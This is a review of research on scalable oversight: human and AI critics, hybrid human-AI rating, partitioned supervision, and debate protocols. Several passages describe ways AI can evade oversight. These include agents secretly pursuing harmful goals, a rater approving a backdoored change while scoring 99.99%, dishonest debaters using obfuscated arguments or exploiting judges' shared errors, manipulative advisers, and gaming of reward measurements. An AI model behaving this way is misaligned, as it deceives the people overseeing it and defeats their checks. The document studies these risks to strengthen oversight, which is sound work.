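Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. It improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but that comparison was not planned in advance. A bonus offered to some participants had no detectable effect.

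The 72 successes are less impressive than they look. In 20 cases, the model gave the correct answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, participants found contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together the right answer from them, or did both. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives well.

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer. This group scored 73%, and the group without the list scored 74%, so the list gave no advantage. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

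In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. In one Lojban question, the two translations differed in a single word, meaning either "cry" or "scream", but GPT-4's explanation also covered the parts that were identical. A participant who confirmed its translation of "at the funeral" might have trusted its conclusion more, although that phrase was the same in both options.

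The study cannot rule out other explanations, such as misleading web pages. Another ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answer did harm, but it shows that some people can research such questions much better than others.

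These were simple forms of help, and a well-trained critic might have done better. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method helped human judges more than just showing them a modern frontier model's preferred answer and its argument for that answer.

### Judging the critique instead of the answer

If an answer is too hard to judge, a critique of it may be easier to judge, and a critique of that critique easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators.

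Two people answered each multiple-choice question. A critic read both answers and gave their own answer with reasons. At the next level, someone read both answers and two such critiques before deciding. That decision takes five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the decision itself), so the fair comparison is with a majority vote of five independent answers.

| Test | One answer | Vote of five answers | Critique | Critique of critiques |
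|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 85.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, and people's confidence rose or stayed the same. They also took less time on every test except mathematics. But much of the improvement came from having more people work on each question. On tests of 64 questions each, the second-level critiques beat the vote by one question on the visual puzzles and by five or six in mathematics, where the advantage was clearest.

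The results were less consistent when people supervised a model that was better than they were. On hard mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. People reached 69% when judging its answers, 70% when judging its critiques, and 66% when judging its critiques of critiques. On English questions, they reached 67% when judging answers, 64% when judging critiques, and 72% when judging critiques of critiques. Across two models and both subjects, people were more accurate than the model outputs they judged in 10 of 12 comparisons, by at most 8.6 percentage points.

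Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. On every remaining question, the model knew or could guess the right answer at least some of the time. The removed questions included the model's most consistent mistakes, which supervisors most need to catch.

If nobody mentions an error at the lower levels of the chain, it is likely to stay hidden at the higher ones. In tests without people, Qwen2.5-14B acted as the critic on questions it found difficult. It answered correctly 98% of the time when both answers it received were right, 56% when one was right, and 1% when both were wrong. A person at the top of the chain might do better, but would have little reason to question something that every lower level agreed on.

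These were small models from 2024. DeepSeek later trained a meta-verifier that judged such reports well, but it too checked only the errors a report mentioned.

### Critics in specialists' work

Critics are now in daily use in software development. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer that OpenAI built because AI writes more code than people can read thoroughly. CriticGPT examined short, isolated pieces of code, whereas the new reviewer can search the whole project and run the code. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) reported that it reviews all of OpenAI's internal code changes and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive.

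ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose to limit its AI reviewer's false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs, so that developers would keep paying attention. OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of those comments may have been wrong, and neither this figure nor the positive reactions measure how many bugs everyone missed. The reviewer and the code writer are also versions of the same model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

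*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds that no leading developer has documented using scalable oversight in production. OpenAI's deployed code reviewer is a partial exception. It checks finished code, but OpenAI has not shown that it improves the labels used in training.

In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight expert developers at the telecoms company assessed AI reviews of ten pieces of code. They complained that some reviews were wordy, irrelevant or wrong, for example about variable types.

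More recent AI critics have impressed scientists. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised the models for reading the papers' code, which they said human reviewers would not do. In one case, a scientist thought a reported error, if real, would invalidate the paper's core data. But confirming such errors can take a lot of work and may not be much easier than finding them. One scientist used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to check a criticism, and another accepted one as apparently correct without reading all of the code.

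Models and experts also notice different things. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared them on papers about microbes and cancer. An expert found four errors in how those papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of these, a miscalculated percentage, but also found three errors that the expert had missed. No model caught the two incorrectly drawn Venn diagrams, and some reported errors that did not exist. The models tended to name the same limitations in the papers, while experts named different ones, so a second expert may add more than a second model.

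A critic may be more useful when a model is trying to mislead someone. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 members of the public made decisions, such as which fund to invest in, with an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it did, users made the choice it was steering them toward 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a second, weaker model watched the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation. The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision with an honest adviser, partly because the second model mistook ordinary discussion of trade-offs for manipulation. Pressure and one-sided advice can be visible in a conversation, but an honest mistake about medicine or law may involve neither.

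Few of these studies show whether critics help experts. Most of the people who worked with and without a critic's help were crowd workers, freelancers or hired raters, and the programmers who tested CriticGPT sometimes lacked the knowledge a task needed. The Ericsson developers and the 45 scientists were specialists, but they rated the critics' output and did not compare their own work with and without it.

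*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) has a better design for such a comparison. Its experiment with 29 professional developers included some code reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments and others that started from a simulated review listing every important issue. The simulated review makes it possible to tell whether a disappointing result comes from the critic missing too much or from people making poor use of even a complete list of errors.

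## What can a person add when the model is the better judge?

A critic leaves the final verdict to a person, which lowers accuracy if the model is the better judge. Developers can instead ask people to judge only the items on which they are likely to do better than an AI rater, and accept the rater's verdict on the rest. Researchers call this hybridization. It can work even when people are less accurate overall, because they may still be better on some items.

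### How hybridization raises accuracy

Only the items that go to people can change the total, so the arithmetic is simple:

**gain over the AI rater = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI rater's accuracy on those items)**

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, for example, the AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to search for evidence. It checked each sentence 50 times. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict among the rest. They used the share of attempts that agreed with this verdict as the rater's confidence.

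For 280 of the 1,918 sentences, confidence was 62% or lower. The AI rater judged 60.5% of these correctly, while a majority vote of people working without its help got 71.3% right:

**280 ÷ 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points**

Sending 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The published averages imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI rater was right about 92% of the time and the human vote about 82%. Sending those sentences to people as well would have lowered accuracy by far more than sending the 280 had raised it.

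A gain of 1.6 points means about 30 more sentences judged correctly. People rated 280 sentences five or six times each, which at 25 ratings an hour took roughly 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct verdict.

The real gain may be smaller than reported. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI rater alone. The reference answers came from trained human fact-checkers. If those fact-checkers tended to make the same mistakes as other people, the comparison favoured the human raters.

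### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI rater could help people rate the sentences it was unsure about. Nine groups saw different parts of its output, and a tenth group saw none of it. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters, which is lower than that of a majority vote.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI rater was right | When it was wrong |
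|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) |

Raters who saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled out most of the benefit. Seeing only quotations helped when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because raters still had to reach their own conclusion. Offering accurate raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay did not reduce over-reliance.

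In a further run, people who saw only the search results and quotations reached 84.5% by majority vote on the 280 sentences, which raised the total to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

By the next round, practice had raised the accuracy of individual raters working alone from 67.3% to 74.1% on these sentences. Hybridization reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with those who saw the evidence, so seeing the evidence no longer made a meaningful difference. Showing people everything, including the AI rater's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%.

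If help stops working once people have had some practice, a method that works for untrained people may not help a specialist with 15 years' experience, and may even hinder them.

### A wider test with a smaller gain

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested hybridization on questions from nine sources, including long stories, graduate-level science, factual searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. More than 420 people answered the questions without AI assistance from the researchers, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, also answered them. The researchers dropped one source because the model got 98.3% of that source's questions right, which left people almost nothing to correct.

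On the 952 remaining test questions, the model scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. The best method of combining the two scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, better than the model alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study like theirs would detect a gain that small only 5.4% of the time. Under the usual statistical standard, 5% of studies would find a difference even if none existed, so this study could not show whether the gain was real.

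People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model could therefore have answered about 78% correctly. But the same figures imply that the model was right and people wrong on about 28% of questions, so people had about three times as many chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one as to correct a mistake.

### Why confidence sent the wrong questions to people

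A model's low confidence shows that a question is hard for the model, but the question may be just as hard for people. On the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence for their source, the model scored 37.7% and the majority vote only 35.2%. Sending all of them to people would have changed the total by:

**122 ÷ 952 × (35.2 − 37.7) ≈ −0.3 percentage points**

In the fact-checking study, using the AI rater's confidence to decide when to rely on people worked because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences the AI was unsure about.

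On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence only about half the time. Adjusting a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy on average doesn't solve this problem. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person choose which answers to check.

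The mistakes did follow patterns that confidence did not reveal. In one set of transcripts, people were better at noticing an AI tutor steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links. A developer could try using a question's content, rather than confidence, to decide whether to send it to a person.

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence questions. One was to show them the model's two most likely answers, which raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

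In the other method, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed on those it was unsure about. This helped with questions that required looking up several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the task into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

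A larger follow-up had similar results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety. A vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

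The researchers tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and form of help. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test questions, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two judges alone. Sending items to people based on the items' content corrected more of the model's mistakes than one confidence-based rule did, but it also replaced more of the model's correct answers.

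People did worse with help in the cases that mattered most, the items Sonnet got wrong. They scored 36.7% on their own and 20.6% after seeing Sonnet's three most likely answers. Shi and colleagues did not establish that people were assigned to these conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

The 12.7% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%. However, none of the three studies used domain experts as raters. Xu and colleagues point out that specialists could do very differently on questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, where their lay participants scored 12.5%.

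Rishub Jain was lead author on the fact-checking study and also led the two later projects, so the disappointing results did not come from critics of the approach.

### Taking advice and combining separate judgments

The smaller gains fit a broader pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared each combination of people and AI with the better of the two working alone, measuring the difference in standard deviations.

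| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | 0.23 worse |
| AI better than people | 0.54 worse |
| People better than AI | 0.46 better |

The combinations did beat people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. A company that compares its assisted staff only with its unassisted staff could therefore conclude that the system works, even if the AI would do better alone.

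In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's advice. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to ignore advice. That would explain why hybridization succeeded in the fact-checking study, since it gave people only the sentences they could judge better than the AI.

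In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this picture is too pessimistic. They reviewed the same research and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition where participants were told whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, which gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

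When people received explanations from the AI and feedback on their answers, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the estimate was uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse. No experiment had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

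Feedback also requires someone who knows the right answer, so it is hard to provide where supervision is most difficult. Experts could learn a model's weaknesses from solved problems and then supervise it on harder ones, but it may make different mistakes there.

In almost all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the decision. Collecting the person's and the AI's judgments separately and combining them afterwards avoids over-reliance on the AI, and evidence from medicine suggests that this can work with experts.

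*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians using only conventional resources, yet the physicians who could consult it gained very little.

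By contrast, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) reports that groups combining diagnoses from physicians and language models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The analysis covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* explains that people and models made different kinds of mistakes, which cancelled out.

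Models have improved since then, and physicians have less to add as the gap widens. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, gets 17% of very hard cases wrong. Physicians can improve on it only if they diagnose some of those cases correctly and the method for combining the diagnoses favours theirs in those cases.

### Specialists who only rule answers out

A problem may also cross so many fields that no single expert can solve it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist a much easier question. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the patient doesn't have heart disease.

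Suppose a patient has one of four possible conditions, each in a different specialty. The developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the patient has the condition in their specialty. A yes identifies the condition, and a no rules out one of the four. The developer then checks how often the model's diagnosis avoids the condition a specialist has ruled out.

If the specialists make no mistakes, a correct diagnosis always avoids it. A wrong diagnosis is one of three wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random, so it matches the ruled-out option a third of the time. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the other 15% of its answers will match in 5% of all cases and avoid it in the remaining 95%. Working backwards gives the model's accuracy. For K options:

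**accuracy = (K − 1) × share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option − (K − 2)**

With four options and a share of 95%, this is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85, and getting this figure didn't require anyone to diagnose the patients whose specialist said no.

However, a "no" carries much less information than a full answer. Measuring an accuracy of 85% with the same precision takes about 3.4 times as many "no" labels as full answers when there are four options, and 17.5 times as many when there are 16. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend combining the estimate from "no" labels with the estimate from any available full answers, giving more weight to the more precise one.

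The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If each of the four specialists wrongly rejects one in ten of the cases that belong to them, about 3% of the "no" labels will rule out the right answer. A model that is 85% accurate will then appear about 77% accurate.

Yin and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real specialists. They generated the labels from questions with known answers, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake or hesitated over a condition that belongs to two fields. Averaged over three runs with 300 "no" labels each, the estimate of a model's accuracy on medical exam questions was almost exactly right. In a test with 16 industries and about 500 company reports, the estimates from "no" labels alone varied too much to be useful.

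The labels can also guide development. Yin and colleagues used them to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, without training the underlying model. The chosen designs did better than standard hand-made ones on three benchmarks.

The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one. Some practical problems come with such a list. When an online service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs.

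Partitioned supervision could help experts oversee a model that knows more fields than any one of them. But it relies on each specialist being right about their own field, so it offers little help once the model is also better than the specialists in their own fields.

### Reasons to keep people who are less accurate

In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) ask why, ethics and law aside, a person should be involved at all if following the AI would give better results. Jain and colleagues answer that models may still have specific weaknesses, and that people are needed to decide what they value and to guard against untrustworthy models.

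#### Authority over values

A model may predict a patient's preferences well, but if the patient says otherwise, the prediction is wrong by definition. Jain and colleagues add that values change, and that models may not be able to work out what people want in entirely new situations.

This is a strong argument for asking the people whose values are at stake, but a weaker one for asking hired raters. In one dataset that Shi and colleagues used, people had to guess which of two replies someone else had preferred in a conversation, and that person's actual preference was the reference answer. A physician who grades a reply on a patient's behalf is also guessing what someone else wants, and a model could be better at it.

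Experts have their own authority over some questions, such as what counts as acceptable practice in their profession. They can often exercise it by writing a standard or setting rubric weights instead of judging every answer.

#### Independence from the model's faults

People are useful as a check if they notice things that another model would miss, even if they make more mistakes overall. Shi and colleagues measured how closely two judges' mistakes coincide, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The score was 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Choosing whichever judge was right each time would have given 78% to 79% accuracy with people and either model, but only 75% with the two models. Similar mistakes are also a problem for panels of automated graders, so adding a person may help more than adding another model.

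This advantage is easily lost. People's judgments moved closer to the model's once they saw its answers, as the drop from 36.7% to 20.6% on Sonnet's mistakes shows. Xu and colleagues also let participants use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of the "human" answers may have been partly AI-generated. To keep judgments independent, a developer should record the expert's verdict before showing them the model's.

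When a person and the model disagree and the developer can't tell which is wrong, the developer can treat the disagreement as a reason to investigate further, but should not automatically side with the person. The developer could spend more expert time on the disputed answers in an evaluation, or leave them out of training.

#### Trust

An AI rater's accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence that it will be honest when it has a reason not to be. If it judges 9,999 of 10,000 pieces of code correctly but deliberately approves one with a hidden backdoor, its accuracy is 99.99%. It would look almost perfect under the deferral baseline, although that one failure might matter more than everything else. Jain and colleagues argue that people can also sabotage decisions, but that institutions have far more experience guarding against sabotage by people.

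Keeping people involved helps only if they can catch the sabotage, and the results on this are mixed. Xu and colleagues showed people records of AI agents at work, some of which had secretly pursued a harmful goal alongside their assigned task. People judged 42.2% of these records correctly, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5-mini. About two-thirds of the agents in the full set had been deceptive, so someone who called every agent suspicious would have scored about 67%.

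People did much better in another of Shi and colleagues' tests. Working alone, they correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans that an AI had made for a robot. This fell to between 81% and 85% with AI help, which is worrying if the helper is the untrusted system.

The need for trust is therefore a good reason to have people control what gets tested and whether a model is released, but not to rely on them to spot sabotage by reading what the model did, at least without better tools.

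### The case for asking people less

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make the opposing case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that if a model's reward depends on experts judging its answers before anyone has tried them, the model can't learn to do better than those experts can recognise. A good strategy that the experts don't appreciate will earn a low reward, and training will discourage it. They propose rewarding models for the measured consequences of their actions. For example, a health assistant could learn from changes in a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from a doctor's opinion of its advice.

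The evidence on hybridization supports part of this argument. People who were less accurate than the AI rater made its labels worse on most of the fact-checking sentences, and training on those labels would have penalised correct answers. In an evaluation, reference answers from less accurate experts can also hide a model's progress.

Measured consequences may arrive years too late to be useful. A measurement can also miss what matters, so a model could raise its reward without helping anyone. For example, a health assistant rewarded only for users' hours of sleep might recommend sedatives.

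Silver and Sutton suggest that users should still set the goals and that their feedback should help determine which measurements count towards the reward. A blood pressure reading can show, without a cardiologist's opinion, whether a treatment is working, but not whether the patient thinks the improvement is worth the side effects.

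## Can a judge pick the right answer by watching two models argue?

A person who knows less than a model may still be able to judge its answer if an equally capable model tries to show what is wrong with that answer. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions that people can't answer on their own.

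### How a debate works

In a typical debate, one model answers a question, and a second model, often a copy of the first, argues that the answer is wrong. They take turns responding, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who is right. When developers use debate for training, the winner gets a higher reward than the loser.

Debate rests on the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can recognise. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, so training them to win will make both models more honest.

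Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. A model has written a change to a program that is too large for the judge to read in full, and the argument goes like this:

1. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
2. The author works through the function step by step and gets the right value.
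3. The opponent disputes a single step, which relies on a function from an outside library.
4. The author quotes the library's documentation.
5. The opponent replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge can now settle the argument by looking up a version number. The rest of the code doesn't affect the verdict, because the opponent chose this point as its best chance of winning.

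Some questions depend on many pieces of evidence taken together. A diagnosis, for example, may rest on ten weak signs. Irving and his co-authors suggested that one model could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work if the pieces of evidence simply add up, but weren't sure it would work in general. They also worried about arguments that depend on concepts the judge can't understand.

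Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. If judges do better with debate, the opponent is probably helping.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest model can defend a false answer by breaking it into claims that are very hard to check. Both models may know the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in experiments Barnes reported in 2020.

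Suppose one model makes an argument with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false step. The opposing model has to pick one step to challenge, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. If it picks any other step, the first model successfully defends that step and the judge accepts a false conclusion.

One solution is to make the author write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. That gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge needs to look at only a small part of the argument.

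Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's job instead. The model that wrote the answer, called the prover, breaks it into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither model can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

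In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% probability of being true. The prover gains nothing on average by insisting that a particular step is certain, because 99.9% is a fair estimate for someone who doesn't know where the mistake is. But across all the steps, these small doubts add up to one expected false step, so the prover has not established the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. But an honest prover can also lose unless its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 essential steps is not stable even if every step is true, whereas a set of overlapping software tests can be, because the case for the code doesn't depend on any single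 test.

The protocol rejects a true answer if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. This is a reasonable tradeoff for safety, but it could be a serious limitation in fields such as mathematics, where long chains of essential steps are normal. Three of the co-authors found an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### How many judgments a debate needs

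Human time is limited, so a useful debate has to give the judge little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum the judge must read, measured in bits. Each bit answers one yes-or-no question.

Suppose a calculation has about a million simple steps, each producing a yes or a no. One model writes down the result of every step. The other either accepts the calculation or gives the number of a step that it says is wrong. The judge needs 20 bits to read that number, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and three more to read the step's two inputs and its result. In general:

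**bits the judge reads = at most log₂(number of steps) + 3**

For a calculation with a billion steps, the judge needs to read 33 bits, only ten more than for one with a million. The judge can't manage with many fewer. A judge who reads 20 bits can reach a verdict that depends on at most about a million facts, even if they choose each bit based on what they have already read, so a question that depends on more facts needs more bits.

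The same kind of limit applies to every problem that debate can settle efficiently. Roughly, these are the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took a very long time.

This result is encouraging for reducing human supervision, but it measures supervision in bits rather than hours. The judge in the proof follows fixed rules and never makes a mistake. A cardiologist deciding whether a dose was appropriate might need half an hour to give a single yes or no. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also seeks to use few human judgments, and likewise models them as an oracle whose answers the protocol can request but cannot challenge.

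### When the judge makes mistakes

If a debate comes down to one judgment, the verdict is only as good as that judgment. Suppose a debate could end on any of a million points, and the judge would be wrong about 0.1% of them. A false argument could win on those 1,000 points, and a dishonest model has an incentive to look for them. The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a debate will work.

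Exploiting a judge's errors in this way is called judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, describes a theoretical paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata found that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

A jury helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. The table shows how often a majority vote is right if each judge is right 80% of the time.

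| How the judges' mistakes are related | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| All wrong together on 10% of questions, otherwise unrelated | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Always wrong together | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, even a thousand judges could not get above 90%. A dishonest debater could push the result lower by steering the argument towards the questions that all the judges get wrong.

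AI judges seem to share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined panels of models that judged how one sentence relates to another, and, as its title suggests, nine models were worth about two independent ones. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to help combine the votes, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a truly independent one. A standard formula shows why adding more models would not help much:

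**effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation between their errors)**

If the correlation between judges is about 0.44, nine judges count as two independent ones, and even an unlimited number would count as only 2.3.

The mistakes may also lean toward accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, this accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges. More votes from judges like these would do little to stop a confident but false argument.

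Asking one person to make several checks has a similar weakness, because extra checks reject more true claims as well as more false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses reviews in which a person questions a single model and rejects its claim as soon as a check fails. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and a true claim passes 95% of the time because the person or the model occasionally makes a mistake. After seven checks, a false claim has less than a 1% chance of surviving, but a true one has only a 70% chance.

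As with DeepSeek's proof checker, repeating a check doesn't catch a mistake that the checker makes every time. A lawyer who has misunderstood a filing rule will apply it wrongly all seven times, so the false claim will pass every check.

Good arguments can also mislead people without involving anything they have misunderstood. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story. Each person read one AI-written debate about the case but not the story itself. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add length, jargon or logical fallacies, or to make more use of first impressions. They rewrote the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect.

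The rewriting shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The four techniques had effects of similar size, none of them statistically clear on its own. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so these tricks were probably more effective than those in an ordinary debate. Training would also select for effective tricks, because it reinforces whatever wins debates.

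Experts may be susceptible too. Liu and colleagues cite research in which irrelevant starting figures influenced trained judges, who also made errors in statistical reasoning.

### Mixed results from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments mostly used questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that reading one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve people's answers. Recchia and colleagues tested a one-round version and also found no significant overall benefit.

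Results improved when the debaters could quote from a story that was hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where one consultant argues unopposed. Many mistakes in consultancy came from the consultant obscuring relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. Debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

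Soon afterwards, Khan and colleagues got the method to work with models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debates between strong models helped weaker judges pick the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further. This was important because persuasiveness could just as easily have helped the debater arguing for the wrong answer.

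But the debates may have helped mainly because the debaters found useful passages. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. A specialist grading a model's work usually has the same documents as the model, and the difficulty is judging what they mean.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks with models as both debaters and judges. When the judges could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer the question directly.

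### A test with 507 people

The largest recent experiment with human judges hid no documents from them. For their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn.

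The 507 participants were laypeople, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants chose between the two statements before and after the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where participants could question a single model, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although participants became more confident.

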